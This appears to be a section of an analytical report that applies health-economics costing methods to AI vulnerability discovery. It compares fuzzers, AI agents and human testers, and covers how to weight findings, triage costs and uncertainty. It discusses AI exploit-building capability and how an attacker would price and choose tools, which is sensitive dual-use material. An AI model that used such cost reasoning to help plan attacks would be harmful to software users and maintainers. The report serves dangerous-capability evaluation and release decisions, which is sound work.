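The number of flaws found with and without AI isn't enough to show what AI adds. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the fuzzer found 34 planted flaws and the teams found 54, a difference of 20. But the teams found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, which implies that no team found two of the fuzzer's 34. Subtracting the counts gives a fairly close answer here only because the teams found nearly everything the fuzzer did.

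With less overlap, the error can be much larger. Suppose a fuzzer finds 10 flaws for $2,000 and an AI agent finds 10 in the same code for $3,000.

| Flaws both find | Flaws the agent adds | Total from both | Agent's cost per added flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | No finite value |
| 8 | 2 | 12 | $1,500 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | $500 |
| 0 | 10 | 20 | $300 |

By count, the fuzzer dominates the agent in every row. That is the right answer for an actor who will use only one method and values all flaws equally. An actor who already has the fuzzer's results needs the last column:

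cost per added finding = cost of the AI system ÷ (its findings − those already found)

That column may matter even for an attacker who has no fuzzer. If the defender runs one and fixes what it finds, the attacker can exploit only the flaws that the fuzzer missed. In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek argues that a flaw every tool finds is worth roughly nothing, because defences against it are in place within days. Vlcek writes for AISLE, which sells AI security analysis and has an interest in the claim, but the reasoning holds wherever defenders run the tools and install the fixes.

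AI models also differ in which issues they find. In November 2026 the security vendor Echo published a comparison of three models that searched three open-source projects with the same harness. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that Echo reduced 446 raw findings to 121 distinct potential issues by removing repeats and false positives. Of these, 100 appeared in only one model's results, 20 in two models' results, and one in all three.

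The search cost $303 with Claude Mythos 5.1, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3. Mythos had the most validated findings, but GLM-5.3 found some that neither of the others did. Mitchell doesn't give the number of issues that only Mythos found, so we can't calculate the cost per additional issue of adding Mythos to the other two. Echo didn't include a conventional tool, so the study doesn't show how much any of these models would add to a fuzzer.

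Some of the disagreement may be chance. Park and Yun reran their system on old bugs that had already led it to new ones. Even the most consistent design found the same new bug again in only 32 of 105 attempts. If one system repeats its own findings that rarely, two models can find very different bugs without differing in ability. To separate chance from ability, an evaluator has to run each model several times and compare the overlap between models with the overlap between runs of the same model.

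### Pricing a combination

Most of the systems in this section combine AI with conventional tools. All seven teams in the AI Cyber Challenge ran fuzzers. *FuzzingBrain V2* credits each flaw to one of two fuzzers, one of which concentrates on suspicious points in the code. Human testers also use scanners, so comparing AI with people partly compares two ways of using similar software.

Combining AI with a fuzzer can also be cheaper and more effective than using AI alone. *From Documentation to Zero-day Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes PDFuzzer, which uses a language model to help a fuzzer test PDF readers. A full run cost between $61 and $92 in model fees, depending on the model. Asking the same models to write the test files directly cost between $76 and $175 and was worse at finding vulnerabilities.

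An evaluator can run a conventional tool with and without AI and calculate the added cost per additional finding. *SeedSmith* (2026), which comes close to this design, describes a system in which a language model writes starting inputs for a fuzzer. Of 59 known bugs, 16 crashed their programs only when the fuzzer had those inputs. On a separate set of programs, the inputs cost an average of $5.28 per target. If they cost the same for all 59 bugs, the total would be about $312, or $19 for each of the 16. This estimate assumes the fuzzer still finds everything it would have found without the inputs.

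This design still gives the fuzzer a smaller budget than the combination, and the best non-AI alternative might be to spend the AI money on more fuzzing. In the hypothetical fuzzer's table, suppose an AI agent can always add three new flaws for $600. After the fuzzer has found eight flaws, another $600 of machine time finds none, so the agent is the better use of the money. After only four flaws, the same $600 would let the fuzzer find three more, and the agent would find no more than the fuzzer. A fair test therefore needs at least three arms: the conventional tool, the tool plus AI, and the tool with the AI budget added to its own.

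The order in which the two methods run also matters, because flaws that both find count towards whichever ran first. The cost per additional flaw therefore means little unless the evaluator states which methods had already run.

Some tools use AI for a small enough part of the work that researchers can replace it with random choice. In *Look Here, Then Decide*, De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026) built a low-cost alternative to searches such as OpenAI's run on the Linux kernel, which they report found 948 vulnerabilities at about $1,280 each. Their system uses conventional analysis to pick out suspicious functions and a small model to decide which to examine first. To measure the model's contribution, they compared its ordering with a random ordering of the same functions. On 75 publicly known flaws, the model's order put the right function in the top 25 in 21% of cases, about 1.4 times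 as often as a random order did.

The whole system confirmed 187 flaws across more than 4,000 projects, but conventional analysis had narrowed the search before the small model ran. Stronger AI agents and human reviewers then checked the candidates, and the study's efficiency claims don't cover that stage. Dividing the small model's running cost by 187 would therefore give a misleadingly low cost per flaw.

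AI can also make a conventional tool available to someone who couldn't otherwise use it. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) describes an AI agent that installed and configured two established bug-finding tools, AFL++ and KLEE. Each tool then ran on five projects, for three hours per project, and found one confirmed bug. For an expert who could have set up the tools, the agent saves some preparation time but adds no findings. For a novice who couldn't have set them up, the best non-AI alternative finds nothing, so both bugs count as AI's contribution even though conventional software found them.

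## Adjusting for the quality of findings

Most of the figures so far weight every finding equally. Ten web pages that reveal which software version they run on therefore count for more than one flaw that gives an attacker control of the server, even though the one flaw matters more to most attackers and defenders. In the ARTEMIS study, scoring findings by severity instead of counting them reversed the ranking of the AI agent and the top-scoring human.

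The usual remedy is to give each finding a weight, add up the weights and use the total in place of the count:

cost per quality-adjusted finding = difference in cost ÷ difference in total weight

A plain count is the special case in which every weight is 1.

### How medicine weights a year of life

Health economists needed weights because some treatments prevent deaths, while others relieve pain without extending life. The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) measures both benefits on one scale by multiplying years of life by a weight for quality of life, where 1 is full health and 0 is equivalent to being dead. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 make 7 QALYs, the same as seven years in full health.

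The weights come from interviews about hypothetical choices. In a time trade-off, an interviewer describes a state of health and asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in that state. Someone who answers "seven" gives the state a weight of 0.7. States that people consider worse than being dead get negative weights.

NICE relies on the EQ-5D, a questionnaire in which patients rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety or depression at one of five levels. The answers can describe 3,125 health states, so researchers ask people to value a sample and estimate the rest with a statistical model. The values that NICE adopted in August 2026 come from 1,200 UK adults, according to Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*. The general public, rather than patients, decides how bad each state is. One reason for this preference,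 according to *The Relative Impacts of Disease on Health Status and Capability Wellbeing*, is that public values may allow more objectivity across diseases.

Critics object that the QALY undervalues people with disabilities. An extra year of life counts as 0.6 of a QALY for someone in a health state weighted 0.6, but as a full QALY for someone in perfect health. One US institute therefore developed a companion measure that values every year of life gained equally. Other critics doubt that researchers can meaningfully add up different people's preferences, or question the model that estimates weights for health states that nobody valued directly.

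The weights also depend on who asks and how. *Valuing health‐related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017) built a set of weights from interviews with 996 people in England. In that set, 5.1% of health states were worse than being dead, compared with over a third in the set NICE then used. NICE never adopted the 2017 set. When Cheng and colleagues applied it to answers from people who called their own health very bad, the average weight was 0.313. The new UK set gives the same answers an average weight of 0.243.

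Such differences can change decisions. Biz, Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching from EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, recalculated 39 past NICE decisions with the new weights. The cost per QALY fell by an average of 11.1% for cancer treatments and rose by an average of 61.4% for non-cancer treatments that don't extend life. The new weights are higher, especially for poor health, so extra years in poor health count for more. Because this narrows the gap between poor and good health, moving a patient from poor to good health counts for less. A 61.4% rise would take a treatment from £24,000 per QALY, which is below NICE's threshold range, to about £38,700, which is above it, with no change in the treatment or its price. NICE acknowledged that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose out.

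### Candidate weights for a finding

Security has no equivalent of the public's value set. Evaluators instead borrow measures that others created for their own purposes, and each measure reflects its creators' values.

The simplest weight is 1 for a real flaw and 0 for a false alarm. Even this depends on who checks, because a security firm may confirm that a bug exists, but a maintainer also has to decide whether it is worth fixing. By November 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidate flaws that Anthropic's models found in open-source software and confirmed 94.2% of them, according to Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard. The confirmed flaws include some that other people had already reported and some that maintainers don't intend to fix. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, examined Anthropic's ledger and found more withdrawn or duplicate entries than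 fixed ones. It also cites curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, where only one of five reported findings proved to be a vulnerability.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10, based on questions such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and whether a victim has to click on something. The base score, which most people use, covers only the flaw's own characteristics. Rapid7 (2023), a security vendor, explains that the base score alone does not measure risk, and that only the organisation running the software can supply the business context. Three flaws scored 3 also don't add up to one scored 9 in the way that three lots of 0.3 QALYs add up to 0.9, because nobody derived CVSS scores by asking how many minor flaws people would trade for a serious one.

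CVSS's designers intended the score to be the same whoever assigns it. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) tested this with 196 professional users, who disagreed about several of the questions that determine the score, even for very common types of flaw. AI models' own ratings are even less reliable as weights. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that, of 1,752 flaws Mythos Preview rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical. Contractors had mostly agreed with the model's ratings in an earlier sample of 198 reports, but Tom's Hardware criticised Anthropic for extrapolating from so few.

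A more useful test for an attacker is whether anyone has built a working exploit. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes an Anthropic experiment with 250 attempts to turn known Firefox crashes into exploits. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. The testers had removed the browser's sandbox and other defences, so giving each success full weight would overstate what an attacker could do to an ordinary user. Counting only demonstrated exploits can also understate the threat, because a flaw that nobody has tried to exploit gets no weight, even if it is dangerous.

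Novelty matters most to people who gain from being first, such as bounty hunters and buyers of secret exploits. A criminal who attacks companies that are slow to install updates can use a publicly known flaw. A flaw's age is a poor indicator of its novelty. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* points out that when a flaw in public code has gone unpatched for 20 years, private researchers may have known about it for much of that time.

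### Bounties as weights: BountyBench

Bug bounties offer weights in dollars. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, rebuilt 25 open-source systems containing 40 flaws on which organisations had paid bounties. They gave eight AI agents three kinds of task, with up to three attempts at each:

- Detect: find a flaw without being told what it is, and write an exploit for it. The exploit has to work on the vulnerable version and fail on a patched one.
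- Exploit: write an exploit for a flaw that the agent has a description of.
- Patch: fix a described flaw without breaking the software.

An agent earned the reporting bounty for each flaw it detected, and bounties ranged from $40 to $30,485. The table shows the Detect results, with the number of flaws and average costs calculated from the published rates and totals. "Custom" agents are the researchers' own, and the costs of the other three are estimates.

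| Agent | Flaws detected | Total bounties | Model cost | Average cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, o3-high | 5 | $3,720 | $123 | $25 |
| Codex CLI, o4-mini | 2 | $2,400 | $70 | $35 |
| Claude Code | 2 | $1,350 | $185 | $93 |
| Custom, Gemini 2.5 | 1 | $1,080 | $66 | $66 |
| Custom, Claude 3.7 | 2 | $1,025 | $203 | $101 |
| Custom, DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | $125 | $115 | $115 |
| Custom, GPT-4.1 | 0 | $0 | $44 | – |
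| Custom, o3-high | 0 | $0 | $368 | – |

The custom Claude agent cost three times as much as the Gemini agent, an extra $136, and found two flaws instead of one. Those two flaws were together worth $55 less in bounties than the one Gemini found, so the Claude agent is dominated when findings are measured by bounty rather than by count.

Weighting by dollars also means that a single flaw can decide the result. An agent that found only the $30,485 flaw would have scored about eight times as much as the best agent, which found five flaws. With 40 flaws and such uneven prices, a ranking by bounty can depend more on which flaw an agent happens to find than on how many it can find.

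Zhang and colleagues subtract the model's cost from the bounties and calculate a gain of $3,597 for the best agent. This is the net benefit compared with doing nothing, using the bounty as a proxy for willingness to pay. It excludes the work of writing a report and the organisation's work checking it, which can involve weeks or months of correspondence.

Bounties reflect what defenders will pay, and a rich company may pay far more than a volunteer project for an equally dangerous flaw. Zhang and colleagues also put no dollar value on Exploit, the task closest to an attack, and note that the harm from attacks is harder to quantify. The custom Claude agent did best on Exploit, with a success rate of 67.5%, while the Codex agent that earned the most for detection had a rate of 47.5%. Someone worried about attacks could therefore rank the Claude agent above the Codex agent, reversing their order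 by detection earnings.

### What attackers would pay

Exploit brokers also publish the prices they offer. *Bugonomics* cites 2024 offers from the broker Crowdfense of $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days, up to $5 million for Android and up to $3 million for Chrome. Customers who pay these prices want exclusive, reliable access that is hard to detect, and providing it may take several flaws and months of work. Valuing individual flaws at these prices would greatly overstate what most findings are worth.

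Prices are also awkward weights for measuring AI's effect, because AI can change them. A price depends on scarcity as well as usefulness. If AI made working phone exploits common, brokers would pay less for each one, and an evaluator using current prices would record a lower value per exploit even as the danger grew. Bounties can change too. Google paid out more than $17 million in 2025, over 40% more than the year before, and changed its Android and Chrome rewards again in 2026.

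A hypothetical example shows how far defenders and attackers can disagree. An AI agent costs $4,000 and finds 24 minor flaws and one that lets an attacker take over the system. A human team costs $12,000 and finds four minor flaws and three takeover flaws.

| Whose weights | Value of a minor flaw | Value of a takeover flaw | Net benefit: AI agent | Net benefit: human team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender who fixes everything | $1,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 | $7,000 |
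| Attacker who can use or sell every takeover | $0 | $20,000 | $16,000 | $48,000 |
| Attacker who needs one way in | $0 | $20,000 for the first, then $0 | $16,000 | $8,000 |

The defender should choose the AI agent. An attacker who can use every takeover flaw should hire the team, which finds two more of them for an extra $8,000. An evaluator who used the defender's weights would report that AI is the better tool, which is wrong for this attacker. An attacker who needs only one way in should also choose the AI agent, but for a different reason than the defender, since this attacker has no use for the 24 minor flaws.

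### From a candidate to an accepted fix

A weight applies to a finished finding, but reports of AI campaigns often count results at different stages of completion. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* separates them into four successive stages. A candidate report is a suspicion that a flaw exists. A validated finding has been reproduced and checked. Proof of impact shows that an attacker could exploit the flaw, and an accepted fix is a repair that the maintainers have reviewed and are ready to ship.

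The cost per item changes between rungs for two reasons. Each rung adds work to the total cost, and items that fail a check drop out of the denominator. The paper gives these formulas, here in words:

- cost per validated finding = (generation + validation) ÷ valid findings
- cost per proof of impact = (generation + validation + impact testing) ÷ exploitable findings
- cost per accepted fix = (generation + validation + preparing fixes + maintainers' review) ÷ valid findings

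Suppose an AI system generates 100 candidate flaws for $5,000. Experts, who cost $100 an hour, spend an hour checking each candidate and find that 20 are real. Testing the impact of each real flaw takes 10 hours, and half prove exploitable. Preparing a fix takes five hours per flaw, and the maintainers' review takes another five.

| Rung | Total cost | Items | Cost per item | Cost per item if generation were free |
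|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate report | $5,000 | 100 | $50 | $0 |
| Validated finding | $15,000 | 20 | $750 | $500 |
| Proof of impact | $35,000 | 10 | $3,500 | $3,000 |
| Accepted fix | $35,000 | 20 | $1,750 | $1,500 |

A report on the same campaign could truthfully give a cost of $50 or $3,500, depending on which kind of result it counts. An accepted fix costs less than proof of impact here because maintainers may fix a real flaw without proof that it is exploitable. The last column shows that a cheaper model saves little while people do the rest of the work. Free generation would cut the cost of a validated finding by a third, but the cost of a proven exploit by only a seventh.

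An attacker never pays for the highest level of finding quality, so the relevant figure for dangerous capability is usually the cost of proving impact. Even a finding with proven impact can fall short of a usable attack. In an Anthropic experiment cited by the *Bugonomics* paper, several hundred attempts cost about $4,000 and produced two crude browser exploits, or about $2,000 each. Firefox's normal defences would have stopped both.

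In real campaigns, findings also wait between stages, which can make the losses look larger than they are. Anthropic's dashboard lists 37,966 candidates but only 6,009 confirmed flaws, mainly because reviewers haven't reached most of the rest. It lists 629 patches for 5,087 reported flaws, partly because patches take time. Dividing the cost of the whole campaign by the 629 patches would count every finding still awaiting review or a patch as a failure.

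### The cost of triage

Validation is often the largest cost. Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* describes a $315 scan of a 1.8-million-line application that returned 3,560 findings. Contrast estimates that triage would cost about $128,000, at half an hour per finding and $72 an hour. Contrast sells security software and recommends monitoring running applications over relying on AI scans alone, so it has an interest in a high figure. Nobody triaged all the findings, and Contrast admits that many weren't worth triaging. Checking only the 1,000 rated high severity would cost $36,000 at the same rate.

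Contrast's smaller test, on 50,000 lines of code, is more useful for comparing methods. The last two columns are calculated from its figures, again at half an hour per finding.

| Scan | Findings | Scan cost | Scan cost per finding | Scan and triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scan | 36 | $3 | $0.08 | $1,299 |
| Specialised agents | 8 | $50 | $6.25 | $338 |
| Claude Security | 19 | $236 | $12.42 | $920 |

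The simple scan is by far the cheapest per raw finding, but it becomes the most expensive when the cost of having someone read the results is included. It also missed the two clearest real flaws in the test, which both other scans found.

Automated triage could reduce these costs. Elastic, a software company, built an AI system that triages bug-bounty reports for roughly $2 each, and its decisions match those of the company's engineers 85% of the time. At that price, triaging Contrast's 3,560 findings would cost about $7,100. But Elastic's system handles reports that people have submitted, and raw scanner output may be harder to triage. When Contrast had three AI models vote on a set of findings, its engineers judged half of those that passed the vote to be false positives.

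An attacker may need less triage than either company, because an attacker can run the exploit on a private copy of the software and discard whatever fails. A defender has to read even a doubtful report in case it is real.

### Whether to weight at all

Counting findings without weighting them is still a value judgement, because it gives a leaked version number the same weight as a server takeover, and almost nobody thinks the two are equally serious. Weights at least let an evaluator compare methods that find different kinds of flaw, and state openly how many minor flaws they consider equivalent to a serious one.

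Readers may see only the total, not the weights behind it. Health economists have spent decades working on their weights, and replacing one set with another still raised some treatments' cost per QALY by more than half. But NICE published its new weights, had researchers test them on past decisions and held a consultation. Evaluators could run a similar test with little effort by rescoring old evaluations under several sets of weights and reporting which conclusions change.

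Chains of flaws are harder to adjust for, because weighting gives each flaw a value of its own. An attacker may take over a machine by combining a flaw that leaks a memory address with another that corrupts memory, when neither would be enough alone. In Anthropic's internal tests of Mythos Preview, Cheng and colleagues were most concerned that the model could build such parts and join them into complete attacks. In the hypothetical example, suppose the agent's 24 minor flaws include two separate chains that each allow a takeover. For the attacker who can use every takeover, the agent's net benefit rises from $16,000 to $56,000, which is more than the human team's. Scoring the severity of each of the 24 flaws separately would not capture this increase.

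One reply is to report costs beside a profile of the results instead of a single total, which health economists call cost-consequence analysis. The *Bugonomics* paper proposes a detailed version for AI campaigns, including raw candidates, accepted findings, severity, exploitability, hours of validation and the cost of failed runs. Readers could then apply their own weights and reprice the results when markets or defences change.

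A profile is enough to compare two methods when one costs no more and does at least as well in every category. Otherwise someone has to decide how many minor flaws are worth a serious one, and a developer deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release can't leave that judgment to the reader. A profile also misses chains of flaws unless the evaluator tests what the findings can do together.

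An evaluator can narrow the disagreement by publishing, next to the profile, the weights at which the ranking changes. In the example, the human team finds two more takeover flaws and 20 fewer minor ones for an extra $8,000. If values simply add up, the team is the better choice when

value of a takeover flaw > $4,000 + 10 × value of a minor flaw

An attacker with no use for minor flaws should prefer the team once a takeover is worth more than $4,000. For a defender who values each minor flaw at $1,000, the threshold is $14,000. Readers who assign different values can still agree on the choice if their values all fall on the same side of the break-even line. If an attacker needs only one way in, or can chain minor flaws together, the values of separate flaws can't simply be added, and the evaluator has to compare the access that each method's full set of findings provides.

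## Handling uncertain and changing costs

Even when evaluators agree on what a finding is worth, they may know its cost only to within a factor of a hundred. Suppose the published figure of $224 per success on the cryptography challenge came from one success in 60 runs. On that evidence, the true cost per success could be anywhere from $43 to $9,000.

NICE distinguishes between uncertainty about how to set up an analysis, about which data to use, and about how precise each number is once the data are chosen. Running a model more times helps only with precision, and most of the uncertainty in AI costs is of the first two kinds.

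| Source of uncertainty | Example | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Few successes | One success in 60 runs | More runs |
| Unmeasured human costs | An assumed wage for an assumed number of hours | Paying people to do the same task |
| Fixed costs | Building the agent, expert prompting | Records of that work, and an estimate of how many attacks will share it |
| Spending caps | Runs stopped at 10 million tokens | Some runs with a much higher cap |
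| Changing prices | A price from last spring | Running the test again |

### One success in 60 runs

One success in 60 runs is a success rate of 1.7%. The exact 95% interval contains the rates that are reasonably compatible with this result. At its lower end, 60 runs would produce at least one success only 2.5% of the time:

1 − (1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.04%

If the true success rate were about 8.9%, the upper end of the confidence interval, 60 runs would produce at most one success only 2.5% of the time. Dividing the $3.81 cost of a run by the rates at the lower and upper ends of the interval gives about $9,000 and $43 per success, respectively.

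The next table shows the same success rate with more runs. The estimate is $229 rather than $224 because one in 60 is slightly less than 1.7%.

| Successes | Runs | Total spending | Cost per success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | $229 | $229 | $43 to $9,000 |
| 5 | 300 | $1,143 | $229 | $99 to $700 |
| 10 | 600 | $2,286 | $229 | $125 to $475 |

For about $2,000 more, an evaluator could replace a 200-fold range with a fourfold one. Until then, $43 is the cautious figure to use.

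### No success at all

A model that never succeeds has no finite cost per success, but its failures still set a lower bound. If none of n runs succeeds, the highest success rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is accurate from about 30 runs upwards. Dividing the cost of a run by 3 ÷ n gives

lowest plausible cost per success ≈ total spending ÷ 3

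Irregular contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 in tokens with one abandoned after $2. The rule of three puts the minimum cost of a success at a third of the amount spent. That is about $3,300 for the first task, which is too much for many small attackers, and 67 cents for the second, which any attacker could afford. These bounds are one-sided. The lower end of a two-sided interval, as in the previous example, would be the amount spent divided by about 3.7, or $2,700 for the first task. Neither method gives an upper limit, since the model may be unable to do the task at any price.

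These calculations assume the runs are independent and equally likely to succeed. That is reasonable when evaluators give the same model the same challenge and reset everything between attempts, but not when one attempt changes the target for the next or when the runs cover different challenges. Suppose 60 failures consist of 12 runs on each of five challenges, and the model either always solves a given challenge or never does. The evaluator then has five observations instead of 60, and the highest plausible share of such challenges that the model can solve rises from 5% to 45%.

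The bound also applies only to the set-up the evaluators tested. An attacker with a better agent may succeed where they failed, so Irregular recommends that evaluators report what they spent on tools and human assistance for the model, as well as on running it.

### Fixed costs and spending caps

Suppose engineers spend $50,000 building an agent that then costs $200 per success, and human experts charge $2,200 for the same result. Each success saves $2,000, so the agent becomes cheaper only after 25 successes. If somebody publishes the agent, others pay only $200 per success. Expert prompting works the same way, because a specialist may spend a week writing a prompt that others can copy for free.

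Spending caps raise a problem that medical statisticians call censoring. A trial may end, or stop collecting bills, before some patients have finished treatment. *Regression methods for cost-effectiveness analysis with different censoring times or terminating events* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes two shortcuts that bias cost estimates. Treating incomplete bills as complete makes costs look too low, and using only patients with complete bills overrepresents those who died early.

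Estimating an attack's cost from successful runs alone resembles the second shortcut, because the runs that succeed before reaching a cap tend to be the quick ones. Dividing total spending by the number of successes avoids that error and gives the correct cost for a strategy of stopping at the cap and starting again. Evaluators can't use that figure to determine what would have happened if the runs had continued. Liu and Chen restrict their analysis to a period for which enough patients remain under observation, and evaluators can likewise state that a result holds only "up to 50 million tokens".

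The cap matters most for long tasks. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that, across 289 software and security tasks, agents use more tokens on tasks that take human experts longer. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. Evaluators who give every task the same cap therefore cut off the tasks for which human experts would charge the most.

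More spending doesn't always improve results. On a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within the standard budget. The point where improvement stops is harder to find in security, where an agent can test its own exploit. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated networks and found no plateau as the computing budget rose.

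Evaluators sometimes have good reason to set a low token cap. UK AISI uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens when it estimates the length of tasks that models can complete, and says that this understates what they can do. Without the cap, models succeed too often for the institute to make the estimate, and using the same cap for every model lets it compare them. The results are useful for tracking progress but shouldn't be used to estimate what an attacker would pay.

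### When the difference in findings is near zero

The incremental cost per finding is harder to put an interval around than the cost per success, because the difference in findings can be positive, negative or zero. Barr, Guggenbickler and colleagues (2023), in *Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, describe a hypothetical treatment that costs $7,980 more than usual care and adds 0.02293 years of life, or about eight days. The estimated ratio is roughly $348,000 per year of life, but its 95% interval is −$372,322 to $102,390, which doesn't contain the estimate.

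The interval comes from Fieller's method, in which the analyst tests one candidate ratio, R, at a time and keeps it if the data are compatible with

difference in cost − R × difference in effect = 0

The left-hand side is the negative of net benefit at a willingness to pay of R. In the example, the analyst keeps ratios of $348,000 or more because the treatment may add almost no life, and ratios below −$372,322 because it may cost more and slightly shorten life. The plausible ratios are therefore outside the two printed limits. The calculation is correct, but a reader who takes the limits for an ordinary interval will think the plausible ratios lie between them.

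Fieller's method also assumes that the differences in cost and effect follow a normal distribution, which is doubtful when the sample is small or a few cases are very expensive. The bootstrap avoids this assumption. The analyst draws thousands of new samples from the original results, allowing repeats, and recalculates the answer for each one. *Economic evaluation of the NET intervention versus guideline dissemination*, a study of care for mild head injury, used both methods.

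The bootstrap works badly when successes are rare. With one success in 60 runs, about 36% of the resamples would contain no success and so have no finite cost. With no successes, the rule of three is the better tool, because every resample would also have none and an analyst who relied on the bootstrap would wrongly conclude that success was impossible.

For net benefit, which involves no division, an analyst can calculate an interval in the usual way at any stated willingness to pay.

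### From simulated draws to an acceptability curve

Probabilistic sensitivity analysis can account for uncertainty in a human cost that nobody measured, which resampling the runs can't do. The analyst gives each uncertain input a range of values with probabilities attached, draws one value for each, and calculates the result. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the combined uncertainty affects the result. Testing only the best and worst cases becomes less informative as the number of inputs grows, because the inputs are unlikely to all be at their worst together.

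NICE requires the ranges to be based on evidence rather than chosen for convenience, and allows structured expert judgement where data are lacking. It also asks analysts to account for correlations between inputs. For example, a difficult piece of software probably raises both the agent's token bill and the hours a human needs. Sampling the two independently would exaggerate the uncertainty about whether the agent or the human is cheaper.

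The simulation can change the central estimate as well as the range around it. If a run costs $4 and the success rate is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the average rate of 5% implies a cost of $80 per success. But the two possible costs per success are $400 and $44, and their average is $222. This is why NICE prefers committees to take their main estimate from a probabilistic analysis unless the model is linear.

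In the earlier hypothetical comparison, an AI agent cost $3,000 more than a fuzzer and found five more flaws. Suppose the model's bill, the triage hours and the number of flaws each method finds are all uncertain, and that ten draws give these results. A real analysis would use thousands of draws.

| Draw | Extra cost of AI | Extra findings | AI is the better buy above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,000 | 5 | $600 per finding |
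| 2 | $2,000 | 8 | $250 |
| 3 | $4,500 | 3 | $1,500 |
| 4 | $2,400 | 6 | $400 |
| 5 | $3,600 | 1 | $3,600 |
| 6 | $3,500 | 7 | $500 |
| 7 | $2,700 | −1 | Never |
| 8 | $4,000 | 5 | $800 |
| 9 | $1,800 | 9 | $200 |
| 10 | $2,500 | 7 | $357 |

Averaging the ten ratios would be a mistake. In draw 7, the worst for AI, the agent costs more and finds less, so its ratio is −$2,700. Including it lowers the average from $912 to $551 and makes AI look cheaper. Dividing the average extra cost by the average extra findings gives $600.

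To build the curve, the analyst chooses a willingness to pay, here meaning the most an attacker has budgeted for one more finding. AI is the better buy in a draw if that budget times the number of extra findings from AI exceeds AI's extra cost. The analyst counts the draws in which AI is the better buy, then repeats the count for other budgets.

| Attacker's budget per extra finding | Draws in which AI is the better buy | Probability |
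|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| $300 | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| $700 | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| $1,000 | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| $2,000 | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| $5,000 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| $100,000 | 9 of 10 | 90% |

Plotting the last column against the first gives the cost-effectiveness acceptability curve. It levels off at 90% because no budget makes AI worthwhile in draw 7. Similarly, Barr and colleagues' curve levels off near 80% because the treatment did worse than usual care in about 17% of their simulations.

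A health service would usually buy the option with the higher expected net benefit, which here is AI for any budget above $600. An evaluator looking for danger should also look at the lower part of the curve. The ratio of $600 suggests that attackers with $300 to spend per finding will stay with the fuzzer, but there is a 20% chance that AI is already the better option for them.

The curve shows how often AI is the better buy but not by how much. At $1,000 per finding, AI's net benefit over the fuzzer averages $2,000 and ranges from a loss of $3,700 to a gain of $7,200. Barr and colleagues therefore also recommend plotting net benefit, with its interval, against willingness to pay. They reviewed 22 Canadian cancer studies and found that five reported no uncertainty in their cost-effectiveness results.

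When a distribution would be mostly guesswork, an analyst can instead report a switching value, the value of an input at which the decision changes. For example, the best human tester in the ARTEMIS study stops dominating the mixed version of the agent at $94 an hour.

### When another $50,000 of testing is worth buying

More testing is worthwhile only if it might change a decision. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the expected value of perfect information, which is what a decision-maker would gain on average by learning every uncertain input exactly, from the expected value of sample information, which is the average gain from one particular study that leaves some uncertainty. A study is worth running if its expected value of sample information exceeds its cost.

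The first quantity can be calculated from the ten draws. At $1,000 per finding, an attacker without further information should choose AI, but would be worse off for it in draws 3, 5 and 7, by $1,500, $2,600 and $3,700. Perfect information would avoid those losses, which average $780 over all ten draws, so no test is worth more than $780 to this attacker.

People who commission dangerous-capability evaluations face a different decision. Suppose a developer can add a perfectly effective safeguard for $300,000. Releasing the new model without it will cause $2 million of harm if the model makes a certain attack cheap, and no harm if the attack is expensive. A $50,000 round of testing correctly identifies whether the attack is cheap or expensive 90% of the time.

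| Chance that the attack is cheap | Best choice without the test | Value of perfect information | Value of this test | Value minus its price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No safeguard | $85,000 | $48,000 | −$2,000 |
| 20% | Safeguard | $240,000 | $182,000 | $132,000 |
| 60% | Safeguard | $120,000 | $6,000 | −$44,000 |
| 90% | Safeguard | $30,000 | $0 | −$50,000 |

In the 20% row, the developer would pay $300,000 for the safeguard if it didn't run the test. With the test, it pays only when the result is "cheap", which happens 26% of the time, so the safeguard costs $78,000 on average. There is also a 2% chance that the test misses a cheap attack, which adds $40,000 of expected harm. The total is $118,000, so the test saves $182,000.

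The developer is least certain in the 60% row, but the test is worth very little there. Even after a reassuring result, a 14% chance of a cheap attack would remain, and the expected harm of $286,000 would be only just low enough to justify leaving out the safeguard. The developer should add the safeguard without running the test and save the $50,000.

All of this depends on the harm estimate, which is usually the least certain number. A developer who expects other people to bear most of the $2 million will also value the test at less than it is worth to the public.

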